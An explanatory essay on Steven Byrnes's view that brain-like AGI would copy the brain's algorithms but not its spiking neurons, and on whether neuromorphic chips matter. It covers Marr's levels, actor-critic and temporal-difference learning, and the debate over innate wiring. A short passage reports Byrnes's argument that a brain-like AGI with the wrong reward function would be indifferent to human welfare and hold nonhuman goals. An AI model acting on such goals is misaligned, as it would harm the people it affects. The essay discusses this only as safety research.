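# Copying the brain's algorithms without its neurons, and whether neuromorphic hardware matters for AGI

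## The claim, its source and the terms it uses

Brain-inspired AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would learn and reason by the same broad methods as the human brain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can figure things out and get things done across science, technology and business as humans and groups of humans can. People disagree about how much of the brain a brain-inspired AGI would have to copy. Brain cells signal to each other in brief electrical pulses, and neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose circuits imitate some features of those cells. Readers might naturally expect brain-inspired AGI to run on such chips.

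Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AGI safety, does not expect neuromorphic hardware to matter for AGI. He said so in 2020, in a three-sentence side note to his blog post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. The note contains a definition, a forecast and an observation, which need different kinds of checking.

Byrnes uses "brain-inspired AGI" to mean a machine that copies the brain's high-level data structures and algorithms, or whose designers reinvent them independently. The machine need not share the brain's low-level details, such as, in his example, spiking neurons. A definition like this can't be false, but it would be useless if nobody could separate the algorithms from the neurons. Evidence about brains can settle whether that separation is possible.

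Byrnes wrote in 2020, "I see no sign that neuromorphic hardware will be relevant for AGI." This is weaker than predicting that the hardware won't matter, because he says only that he saw no evidence for it at the time. When a reader pressed him in the comments, he agreed that he wouldn't rule it out. He also doesn't say what would count as "relevant", which matters a lot.

The observation that most neuromorphic researchers focus on low-power sensors is qualified with "as far as I understand", and anyone can check it against what the researchers were building. It gives the forecast some support, since a field that isn't aiming at AGI is less likely to contribute to it. But a field can contribute to AGI without aiming at it. Graphics chips began as hardware for drawing pictures, and AI developers found a use for them that their designers had not planned.

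### The argument around the side note

The side note's definition makes more sense in the context of the longer argument it interrupts. Byrnes starts out pessimistic about neuroscience, suspecting that the brain does some useful things in ways that nobody will ever work out in practice. One of his examples is a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 using an evolutionary search on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit worked, but it relied partly on side effects such as stray electrical coupling between components, and it ran differently on nominally identical chips. Byrnes thinks neurons offer evolution far more of these side effects to exploit than logic gates do.

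Byrnes's biological example is the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons. He quotes a history of neuroscience according to which biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how it works, though he adds that he did not follow up the references. But the cluster simply produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do with a single line of Python. Byrnes generalises that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and why it helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same useful thing.

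A rhythm generator is an easy case for this principle because its output is simple to describe. The useful part of what a circuit for planning or language does may be much harder to describe. Byrnes holds the principle most firmly for the neocortex, the large folded sheet on the outside of the human brain, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns and making predictions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates instincts. Evolution might have kept some instinct because it helped in 500 typical situations and hurt in another 499, and then there would be no simple description of what the instinct computes. His broader view is that people already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence. He calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and concedes that many people far more knowledgeable than he is don't share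 it.

### Neurons, algorithms and Marr's three levels

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. When enough input arrives within a short time, it fires a spike, a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels down its fibre to its synapses with other cells. Much of learning consists of synapses growing stronger or weaker. The artificial neural networks behind most current AI also have units with adjustable connections, but each unit passes on a continuous number instead of pulses. A spiking neural network does use pulses, but it is still software and can run on any computer.

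An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and a data structure is the form in which a system stores information, such as a map, a table of values or a sorted list. The two depend on each other. Someone looking up a name in an alphabetical phone book can open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat with the remaining half. The same procedure fails if the pages are shuffled.

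The usual way to relate all this to physical machinery comes from *Vision* (1982), by the British neuroscientist David Marr. Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing device takes three levels of explanation, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level concerns what the register computes and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition follows the rules shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are rearranged or paid for in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Addition follows these rules whichever numerals and machine are used.

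The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. The register needs a way to write numbers and a procedure for combining them. Marr chooses decimal digits, added from right to left with a carry whenever a column passes nine. The choice of notation, which a programmer would call a choice of data structure, affects which tasks are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals.

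The bottom level is the physical device. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same right-to-left procedure as the cash register, with a hand and a pencil in place of wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

Marr places action potentials (spikes) and the workings of synapses at the physical level. Byrnes's definition therefore keeps Marr's top two levels and drops the physical one, as a reader commented under his post.

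Marr describes the levels as loosely coupled but not independent, and says some algorithms suit some hardware better than others. A brain has around ten thousand times as many connections as cells, because nerve fibres can grow individually and in three dimensions. Wires on a chip lie more or less flat, so engineers often do steps one after another where a brain would do many at once. A programmer can always rewrite a parallel procedure as a serial one, so the mismatch is more likely to make the computation slow or expensive than impossible.

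Marr also urges extreme caution about inferring algorithms from physiology. The exact millisecond at which a neuron fires may be an accident of the cell's chemistry, or it may carry information that the algorithm uses, in which case a copy would need to keep the timing in some form. Marr's scheme has names for both possibilities but no method for telling them apart. Most of the serious disagreement over whether a machine can do without spikes is about which details of neural activity are part of the algorithm.

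### Two kinds of chip and four kinds of relevance

A conventional chip, such as a laptop's CPU or the GPUs used to train AI models, is a digital processor that works in step with a clock. It keeps most of its data in memory separate from its computing circuits and moves data between the two.

A neuromorphic chip imitates features of nervous tissue, typically by placing memory beside computation and working only when a signal arrives. Many of these chips pass spikes between their units. Their main attraction is that they can use very little power.

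The choice of algorithm and the choice of chip are thus separate. A researcher can simulate a spiking network on a GPU, and someone could in principle take an algorithm from the neocortex, strip out the spikes, and then decide to run it on a neuromorphic chip anyway. So the definition in Byrnes's side note does not by itself establish the forecast. Whether the forecast is right depends on what "relevant to AGI" means, and there are at least four things it could mean:

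- The hardware could be necessary in principle, so that no machine without it could be an AGI.
- It could be part of the first AGI that anyone builds, even though other hardware would have done.
- It could be an advantage later on, when people want AGI that is cheaper, smaller or less hungry for power.
- It could be a source of ideas, if work on the chips taught people something about the algorithms, whatever the finished AGI ran on.

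In a comment under the 2020 post, a reader objected to the side note and wrote that something like neuromorphic hardware would be essential for anything near human-level efficiency in power and space. The reader agreed that AGI does not require such hardware, and that the first version would probably be software on chips not dedicated to AGI. The objection was about later machines, especially robots that would carry a human-level mind in a computer the size of a brain.

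Byrnes answered that AGI doesn't need that level of efficiency to be practical. He also guessed that engineers would move quickly from general-purpose processors to an ASIC, a chip designed for one particular kind of computation. He expects it to look like a typical digital chip, with a clock and registers, because engineers are good at designing those and one would probably be adequate. He put the chance that the first ASIC able to run a human-level AGI algorithm would use spikes at under 10%, and said he would not feel comfortable going below 1%, though he added that the number was "not really based on much". The estimate is only for the first such ASIC, which need not be the hardware that runs the first AGI, and it doesn't cover neuromorphic chips that work without spikes. He declined to guess what chips superhuman AGIs might one day design.

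Byrnes also raised the possibility that the algorithms of human intelligence fit spiking neurons rather badly, and that evolution used spiking neurons anyway because it had nothing else to work with. A fast serial processor might then offer shortcuts that no animal could have used. He presented this as a real possibility and did not claim to know how likely it is. It is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the brain's algorithms must run best on brain-like hardware, but it is not evidence that such shortcuts exist.

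The reader thought today's neuromorphic work would help to inspire some future design. Byrnes is more open to low-level detail than the side note might suggest. He told another commenter that he took little interest in fast approximate methods of Bayesian inference (updating beliefs on evidence) until he had learned which part of the brain might use them and how they might work at the level of neurons. He wants to leave neurons out of the finished machine, but he hopes people will find the algorithms partly by studying them. This supports doing neuroscience, but the argument does not automatically extend to chip design.

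Which system counts as the first AGI also depends on the definition, and Byrnes's is demanding. In January 2026, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he still did not count the language models of the day as AGI. His test case was founding a company and growing it over some years to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human intervention. Others define AGI differently, and someone who thinks it already exists on conventional chips will consider the question about the first AGI settled.

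### Byrnes and his attitude to brain-like AGI

Astera's *Steve Byrnes* page describes him as a Boston-area physicist who works on AGI safety, mostly by thinking about neuroscience and algorithms. When he wrote the side note, he was still a physicist at Draper, a non-profit research laboratory, where his projects included atomic clocks, transistors and brain-computer interfaces. He moved to AGI safety in March 2021. He does not write as a neuromorphic engineer, which is a reason to take his "as far as I understand" literally.

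Byrnes also does not write as an advocate of building brain-inspired AGI. In a second side note in the 2020 post, he separated the claim that it is likely from the claim that it would be better for humanity than other kinds of AGI. He had grown more sympathetic to the first claim but was undecided about the second, and he called whether it is true an urgent research question.

His later series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), which he has kept revising, is more pessimistic. In it he changes the name to "brain-like AGI" and asks how anyone could use such a system safely. He expects its source code to contain a reward function, a part that determines what the system finds good or bad, as pain and hunger do for people. Programmers could write any reward function they liked, but he argues that the wrong one would make the AGI callously indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet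 knows what the right one is.

The first post of the series, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, treats brain-like AGI as one of several possibilities that deserve contingency planning. In the July 2024 version, Byrnes estimates a well over 50% chance of an AGI brain-like enough for the series to be very relevant. When asked for a date, he says a superintelligent version is between 5 and 25 years away, but allows that it might come sooner or later.

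That July 2024 version also restates Byrnes's position on hardware, which does not require spiking neurons or dendrites, the branching fibres on which neurons receive most of their input. He points out that conventional silicon can simulate neurons, and can presumably run brain-like algorithms using whatever low-level operations suit it, much as a C program can be compiled for different processors. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* still describes brain-like AGI running on a silicon chip. Byrnes thinks the main thing stopping even small companies from building AGI is that nobody knows the right algorithms. This is an uncomfortable conclusion for someone who regards brain-like AGI as a threat, because the need for a new kind of chip would at least have delayed it.

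## What it means to copy the brain's algorithms and leave out its neurons

Two years after the side note, Byrnes gave a fuller definition in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*. He imagines researchers writing code whose algorithmic ingredients, copied or reinvented, are similar to those that give people general intelligence. The code would then do the same kinds of intelligent things people do, "for the same underlying reasons".

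A chess program can choose the same move as a grandmaster by checking millions of positions, which no grandmaster does. The condition about reasons in Byrnes's definition means that program isn't brain-like, however well it plays. A program that first picked out a few promising moves, using something like a human player's trained intuition, would be closer, even if its author knew no neuroscience.

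Byrnes is flexible about almost everything else, and he doesn't think the machine needs a counterpart for every part of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series (last revised in January 2026), he points out that people can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum, the structure at the back of the skull that helps coordinate movement. An adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain.

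The machine doesn't need spikes or dendrites either, and it doesn't have to evolve. Programmers could have a computer breed and select candidate programs over many generations, but a learning algorithm that someone wrote by hand would also count. The machine doesn't have to be conscious. Byrnes defines it by how it figures things out, so even someone who is sure that no computer could ever feel anything can accept the definition.

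Byrnes compares the situation with early guesses about flight. Someone in 1870 guessing how people would eventually fly might have bet on a machine like a bird, a better airship, or something nobody had thought of yet. All three bets would have been partly right. The Wright brothers took a great deal from large soaring birds, but their aeroplane didn't flap its wings. It had propellers, as some airships did, and many new parts. He admits this is only one example.

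The analogy also creates a difficulty for him. Birds flap to push themselves forward, so to leave flapping out, the Wrights had to know what it was for and get thrust another way. Anyone who leaves out spikes will likewise have to replace whatever the spikes contributed, if anything.

### An actor, a critic and a model

"Similar algorithmic ingredients" is vague, and readers of the series asked Byrnes what counts as similar. He answered that the most important factor is probably whether a program uses actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. If it does, there is a good chance that some of what he writes about brain-like AGI applies to it, and otherwise probably not.

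Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program tries something, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. A model-based program also learns to predict the results of different actions, so it can try out a plan in simulation before acting. A model-free program has no such simulation and repeats whatever has tended to bring reward.

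The actor is the part of the program that proposes what to do. The critic judges how well things are going by forecasting how much reward is still to come. Forecasts are useful because a reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. A standard way to train both parts, temporal-difference learning, compares each forecast with the next one. Suppose the critic's forecast in situation s is V(s), and the program then collects a reward r and ends up in situation s′. The error in the forecast is

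δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The critic moves V(s) a little in the direction of the error. The actor becomes more likely to repeat what it just did if δ is positive, and less likely if δ is negative.

For example, a rat at a junction in a maze might expect 2 units of food. It turns left and finds nothing, but it recognises a corridor that usually leads to 5. Ignoring γ, the error is 0 + 5 − 2 = 3, so the rat will be more inclined to turn left next time even though it hasn't eaten anything yet. A rat with a model could have imagined the corridor while still at the junction and used the critic's forecast for it to decide which way to turn.

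Byrnes announced the end of the series in May 2022, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*. He wrote that the aspects of a brain-like AGI that matter for safety would have much in common with this kind of program, but with a "multi-dimensional value function", meaning that the critic would forecast several quantities separately instead of a single total. He expects the whole to differ from any known algorithm.

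The criterion therefore covers a family of programs that Byrnes describes as big and diverse, including some that play video games and are nothing like an AGI. But it does clarify what he means by "high-level". A programmer can express rewards, forecasts and plans in ordinary code without mentioning neurons.

### How the idea differs from its neighbours

Whole brain emulation means simulating one particular brain in detail, using data from a scan. If the scan were good enough, nobody would need to know how the brain thinks, much as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read. The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to understand the brain's algorithms, but could then leave out the details of its neurons.

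In the comments on *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, a reader asked Byrnes what his argument implied for uploading minds. He replied that he expected human-level AGI to come first. He doubted that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would produce someone who felt and behaved like the original person. He suspected that some circuits, especially in the brainstem, depend on subtler things that the scan would miss.

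An emulation would also have the memories and wishes of the person it came from, while a brain-like AGI would start with neither. In *Two subsystems* (2022), the third post of the series, Byrnes argues that such an AGI will by default have radically nonhuman motives. His example is a programmer who wants an AI to make money and so rewards it whenever a certain bank balance goes up, which is unlike any animal's instinct.

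A spiking neural network, by contrast, resembles the brain in its smallest parts and possibly in no other way. One trained to sort photographs would have spikes but no goals, plans or model of the world. By Byrnes's definition, it would be less brain-like than a planning program that didn't use spikes. Neuromorphic hardware is a separate category, since a chip is not an algorithm. The commenter who defended neuromorphic chips under the 2020 post thought the first "neuromorphic AGIs" might even use analog chips with continuous signals instead of spikes.

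Brain-like AGI is much harder to distinguish from present machine learning. Machine learning already uses actor-critic methods. Most artificial networks also start with random connections and have to learn everything, as Byrnes believes most of the brain does. Since reinventing the brain's algorithms counts as well as copying them, a company could in principle build a brain-like AGI without meaning to.

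Byrnes once listed abilities of the brain that popular algorithms mostly lacked. One was forming a thought such as "I'm going to the store", which combines an immediate action, predictions about the near and distant future, and a plan that can change along the way. A reader asked whether a language model that plans by writing out its reasoning might qualify. Byrnes deleted the passage in response. He still believed something like it was true, but he said it would take some work to pin down. The definition is therefore least precise about language models that write out their reasoning, which are the systems people would now most like to apply it to.

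### Two borderline networks and a rival name

Among the readers who asked where the line was, one with a background in computational neuroscience offered two test cases. The first is a predictive coding network, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it and receives back only the errors. Some neuroscientists think the cortex works roughly this way. The second is a neural Turing machine, a neural network with a separate memory it can read and write. It has no obvious counterpart in brain tissue.

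Most people would probably guess that only the predictive coding network is brain-like. Byrnes at first replied that both descriptions were at too low a level to be very relevant to safety. He cares more about roughly what a system learns to minimise or maximise than about how it does so. Someone could train a neural Turing machine on labelled examples or by reinforcement learning, and he considers that difference more important. When another reader pointed out that this didn't answer the question, Byrnes agreed and offered the actor-critic criterion.

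A predictive coding network doesn't meet the criterion by itself, because it makes predictions but doesn't choose actions or receive rewards. It could still serve as the model inside a larger program that meets it. A neural Turing machine could also meet the criterion if someone used it to build a program with an actor, a critic and a model.

This makes sense in a series about safety, where the main worry is what the machine will try to do, but it is less helpful for deciding what hardware the machine needs. Byrnes said his series would stay mostly at Marr's top level, but the 2020 side note also covers the middle one. How a network reduces its errors belongs to the middle level, and if spikes do something that ordinary code can't easily replace, they probably do it there. A program could pass the actor-critic test and still lack whatever makes people learn so quickly.

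Another reader wondered whether "mind-inspired" would be a better name. If only Marr's top two levels matter, researchers might make a lot of progress with psychology experiments before studying the brain. The reader also worried that "brain-inspired" suggests neural networks, when many cognitive scientists describe the mind in terms of fast, approximate probabilistic reasoning.

Byrnes answered that he hadn't seen a convincing case of someone getting from psychology to algorithms without thinking about how the brain is built, except perhaps in the very early work of Stephen Grossberg, who models the brain mathematically. He thinks psychological data reflect a mix of the learning algorithm, what a person has learned, and instincts. An AGI designer mostly wants the algorithm, but experiments mainly reveal what adults have learned and which instincts infants have.

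The reader replied with three recent papers, including one on how people's planning strategies change over time, and suggested studying the built-in biases that guide human learning, which might not require studying neurons. "Mind-inspired" seems a fair name for the finished machine, but Byrnes's name better fits the research he expects to lead to it, in which people piece together evidence from every level.

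### Why copying might be easier than understanding

Byrnes disagrees with the common assumption that the brain is so complicated that a machine with its algorithms must be centuries away. His reasons, spread over several posts, can be summarized as four premises.

**A circuit's useful function can be simple even if its mechanism isn't.** His example is the stomatogastric ganglion, whose rhythm a programmer can replace with something as short as sin(2πt). The real mechanism is untidy. According to the history of neuroscience he quotes in the 2020 post, the neuroscientist Allen Selverston published an essay in 1980 asking whether such circuits could be understood at all, and the picture has only become more complex since. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and a single cell changes its composition and function over time.

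The variation between animals arguably helps Byrnes's case more than he says. If one neuron behaves differently in two lobsters whose stomachs both work, then a working rhythm doesn't depend on that neuron behaving in one particular way. But a lobster needs more from the ganglion than a sine wave, because its rhythm has to cope with changes in the water and in the animal's own body. The line of code replaces only the part of the ganglion's function that an AGI might need.

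Byrnes therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. One of the worm's neurons might release a molecule that slightly changes how the worm twitches, and so how visible it is to predators, or the molecule might just be waste. Nobody could easily find out which, because the effect might matter only in a situation that arises once in a dozen generations. Human intelligence, by contrast, refers to a definite set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a new technology.

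A reader objected that Byrnes was comparing unlike things, and Byrnes agreed but said it was deliberate. He thinks any single thing the worm does, such as fleeing a predator, will be far easier to understand than human intelligence. The comparison works only if understanding the worm means understanding every way its nervous system helps it survive and reproduce.

Byrnes's principle that people can write code for anything useful a brain circuit does is too strong if taken literally. Many circuits in an adult's brain are useful because of what that person has learned, and those circuits may have no simple description. Byrnes himself mentions, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the thousands of hard-to-describe habits and hunches of a charismatic salesperson, and he doubts that anyone could reliably read such things out of a brain-like AGI. To defend the principle, he has to separate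 how the brain learns from what it ends up knowing.

**A learning algorithm is simpler than what it learns.** Artificial networks show this clearly. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each connection strength w by the rule

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L measures how badly the network is doing and η sets the size of the step. The rule nudges every connection in whichever direction reduces the error. It fits on one line, but after a computer has applied it to millions of connections many times over, the result is a network that nobody can fully explain. Nobody had to design that complexity.

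Byrnes believes that parts making up more than 90% of the human brain by volume "learn from scratch", including the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum. He means that their signals are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning during its lifetime. Genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns.

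Byrnes also argues that the learning rules more or less have to be simple. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like any problem their ancestors faced. He can imagine how an algorithm based on very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur and things are often made of other things, might eventually arrive at quantum mechanics, but not how a huge collection of special-purpose tricks would.

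This is a good argument that the algorithm isn't full of knowledge about particular subjects. It is a weaker argument that people will find the algorithm soon, because a general method can still have many parts that work only in combination. One reader made a similar point about the genome, which is small for something that specifies a brain. The reader thought any information it holds about learning is probably compressed, so it would look like noise and be hard to discover. Byrnes replied that he doesn't expect anyone to reach AGI by studying the genome. He cites its size only as a limit on how complicated the design can be.

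**An algorithm is simpler than the physical thing that runs it.** Byrnes compares knowing how to build brain-like AGI to knowing how to train a ConvNet, a type of neural network often used to recognise images. Understanding the brain in full would be more like explaining every feature the trained network had learned, along with the physics of the chip that runs it. Thousands of programmers can train a ConvNet, but few of them could say much about transistors.

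The brain's physical layer may be much messier than a chip's, given all the side effects that evolution can exploit. Byrnes applies the same thought to glia, the other main type of cell in the brain, while warning that he knows almost nothing about them. He guesses that removing the glia would break many of the brain's computations, but that if glia had never existed, evolution would have produced other circuits that did the same job. If he is right, a type of cell can be essential to a living brain but irrelevant to someone copying its algorithms. Researchers can't tell whether a part matters to the algorithms just by damaging it and observing what goes wrong.

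**An AGI doesn't need many of the brain's parts.** Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, which supplies rewards and instincts. In *Two subsystems*, he is fairly confident that an AGI would need curiosity to become intelligent. He thinks it may also need some push to pay attention to human language and activity, because a purely curious machine might go on forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Both drives might matter only early on, since an AGI that already understood the world would look for new information because it had learned that this helped it get things done.

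A copy of the brain's algorithms can leave out hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the circuit that controls the muscles during vomiting. He argues that it can also leave out the social instincts. High-functioning sociopaths, many autistic people, and a well-known patient who has no amygdala and feels few negative social emotions all have general intelligence, yet their social instincts differ greatly from one another's and from other people's.

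These cases are good evidence that people can do without each of these things separately. They are weaker evidence that people can do without all of them at once, because someone who lacks one part of the brain still has the others, which may compensate. Byrnes also says he doesn't really know what belongs on the list of essentials. One entry is the Steering Subsystem's general involvement in setting up the Learning Subsystem, and he calls his own account of it unhelpfully vague. That entry could turn out to be minor or to contain much of the difficulty.

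### How much is innate

The premises about learning and about unnecessary parts both rely on dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that doesn't. Byrnes accepts that the second part would be hard to copy. He thinks the circuits behind human altruism, for example, could be "a frightfully complicated mess". But he argues that an AGI can be intelligent without such circuits. This preserves the claim that copying is easier than understanding, but it also means that the parts of the brain he expects developers to skip are the ones that might make an AGI care about people.

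Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, places much more weight on what animals have from birth, as the laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* explains. Most animals do very well with little learning. Bees don't have to learn how to pollinate, and flies don't have to learn how to dodge a swatter. People learn for far longer, but Zador thinks that even they have circuits ready for language. He compares the genome to a study guide that condenses a novel into its main plot points, and he would like to give AI similarly compact rules that unfold into useful wiring.

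His laboratory tried a small version of this. Nikhil Bhattasali, a student there, built part of the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, into a simulated worm with about two dozen neurons. The simulated worm learned to swim by reinforcement learning, much faster with the built-in wiring than without it.

Byrnes objects that Zador's 2019 paper treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might differ sharply from the brainstem. The objection has some force, because bees, flies and worms have no cortex. Byrnes agrees that animals have many innate behaviours, and mentions a mouse brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The swimming worm shows that good wiring helps with movement, but it leaves open whether the human cortex contains innate knowledge of language or physics.

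Zador's view is also only a limited challenge to the idea of leaving out neurons. If he is right, a machine with the brain's algorithms would need a good deal of the built-in wiring that evolution produced, and people would have to discover that wiring, which would slow the copying. But a programmer can write wiring into software, as was done for Bhattasali's worm, which was a computer program.

### Whether the cortex runs one algorithm

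Byrnes believes that the whole cortex more or less runs a single learning algorithm, a view that neuroscientists call cortical uniformity. If so, people have only one to discover. The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. He thinks the natural explanation is that one algorithm does different jobs when given different inputs, just as engineers can train the same type of artificial network to produce text, images or music.

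He finds a further clue in the anatomy of the cortex, which has about three layers in some places and about six in others, with gradual transitions between them. Two variants of one algorithm could blend into each other like this, but two unrelated algorithms couldn't, because a program halfway between a sorting procedure and a solver for logic puzzles would do neither job.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's ideas, describes uniformity as popular in neuroscience. Byrnes is less sure how widely people share his views. He counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins as probable allies on learning from scratch. He places most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, on the other side. They think the mind contains many specialised modules that evolution shaped for particular tasks. *The Brain as a Universal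 Learning Machine*, an essay on Byrnes's side of the dispute, points out that the two views lead to very different predictions about the likely route to AGI and how much neuroscience will help.

*Structuring Intelligence* argues for specialisation on grounds of efficiency. Evolution tends to find and keep the simplest structure that is good enough, so vertebrate brains must have so many distinct regions for a reason. The paper suggests that intelligence involves a variety of tasks, and that no single way of representing information could handle them all as efficiently as a set of modules.

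Byrnes can accept much of this. He cites a 2016 study that distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex, and he allows that the areas differ in their wiring and settings. He says future researchers could copy these differences from the neuroscience literature, and that some of them probably just speed up learning. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on uniformity, and that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch. They would count under his definition, but they would be extremely hard to reverse-engineer, so his optimism about copying the cortex surely depends on uniformity to some extent.

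A reader who knew the neuroscience well disputed the idea that the cortex begins with useless connections. Natural selection would favor useful connections from the start, such as ones that detect edges, since edges have been around for as long as eyes have. The orderly maps of the senses in the cortex look much the same in species that have evolved separately for up to 64 million years. And in animals that had never seen anything because experimenters kept their eyelids shut, cells in the visual cortex still responded to lines at particular angles.

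Byrnes asked whether those animals had also lacked retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. If the animals still had these waves, the cortex might have been learning from them, as a kind of practice data. His own reason for thinking that some connections start out random was that there are too many for the genome to specify. The cerebellum has 50 billion granule cells and the genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so even one byte per cell would be more than 50 times what the genome can hold. The genome therefore can't list the connections one by one, but it could still contain a rule that generates useful ones, which is very close to what Zador has in mind.

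Evidence from newborns is also difficult to interpret. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. But he warns that even basic observations are in dispute. Two well-known books report that newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults, while other researchers have found that they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old baby has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, so almost anything it does could be learned.

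The two of them ended up closer than they began. Byrnes pointed out that built-in assumptions don't have to be ready-made connections. A ConvNet starts with random connections, but its architecture biases it toward patterns among neighbouring pixels. He then asked whether code that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like a program that learns from scratch. The reader agreed that it might, and didn't think that what evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary, but still expected the specification for such a program to contain a great deal of genetic information. The reader also thought Byrnes hadn't shown that his proposed system could do what a mind does.

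Nobody can take that step until somebody builds such a system or gets much closer to one, and many neuroscientists expect that to take far longer than Byrnes does. He acknowledges that many of them think understanding the human brain will take centuries, but argues that they have a different project in mind. He agrees that it will take centuries to learn every calculation in the brain and how the cells carry each one out.

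This probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but not all of it, since he also reports meeting people who find it laughable that anyone might understand the learning parts of the brain well enough for AGI within 20 years. He thinks they are far too confident, and says it could take 5 years or 100. His premises don't narrow that range much, because they only compare the difficulty of two tasks. Copying the brain's algorithms could be vastly easier than understanding the whole brain and still not happen within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

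## Brain algorithms that already run on ordinary chips

Nobody has built a whole brain-like AGI, but for decades programmers have run what look like pieces of the brain's algorithms on conventional chips. These programs are a practical test of the distinction between algorithms and neurons in Byrnes's definition. If people can write an algorithm down, match it to recordings from animals and list what the program leaves out, then the two can be separated at least some of the time.

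### Learning to expect a reward

The best-studied case is temporal-difference learning, the method for training a critic introduced earlier. After each move, the program works out the error δ in its forecast and then corrects the forecast by a fraction α of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

In Python this takes two lines:

```
delta = r + gamma * V[s_next] - V[s]
V[s] = V[s] + alpha * delta
```

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1, so that later rewards count in full, let α be 0.5, and let every forecast start at 0. On the first trial, the error is 0 until the juice arrives. The error is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the forecast for the wait rises to 0.5.

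On the second trial, the change from light to wait produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, even though the monkey hasn't had any juice yet, and the forecast for the light rises to 0.25. The juice is now only half a surprise. On the third trial, the light itself is good news. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its forecast just beforehand stays at 0, and the error when the light appears is 0 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. Over further trials the error keeps moving from the juice to the light:

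| Trial | Error when the light appears | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the juice then fails to come, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared this error with recordings from dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that send signals to many other areas. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they responded to the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the neurons fell well below their usual firing rate exactly when the juice should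 have come, more than a second after the light.

These are the same three patterns as in the example. A neuron can't fire a negative number of times, so Schultz and colleagues assumed its output was δ plus a constant background rate. In a later experiment with several steps, monkeys' dopamine neurons also tracked the size of the error as it rose and fell. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, calls this the most complete match with the algorithm reported up to then.

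A match in firing patterns doesn't prove that the brain learns from the signal. Schultz and colleagues also cite experiments in which animals were slower to learn to press a bar for food when drugs blocked their dopamine receptors. Dopamine therefore probably helps with learning, but these experiments aren't evidence that it carries δ in particular.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced temporal-difference methods in the early 1980s, well before anyone made this comparison. They were inspired by data on how animals learn to predict things, including an effect psychologists call blocking. If food always follows a light, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If the experimenter then plays a sound with the light, and food still follows, the rat learns nothing about the sound. An error-driven algorithm does the same, because the light already predicts the food, leaving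 no error to correct.

Temporal-difference learning went from animal psychology to computer science, and then to neuroscience. It looks like a good example of the route from psychology to algorithms that Byrnes doubted, though it is a single component and not a design for a mind.

The two lines of Python contain no spikes, synapses or dopamine. They also avoid a problem the monkey's brain has to solve, which is keeping track of the time since the light came on. Schultz and colleagues wrote that virtually nothing was known about how neurons do this. Their model used a separate signal for each time step after the light, each with its own adjustable weight, which a programmer can implement with a counter.

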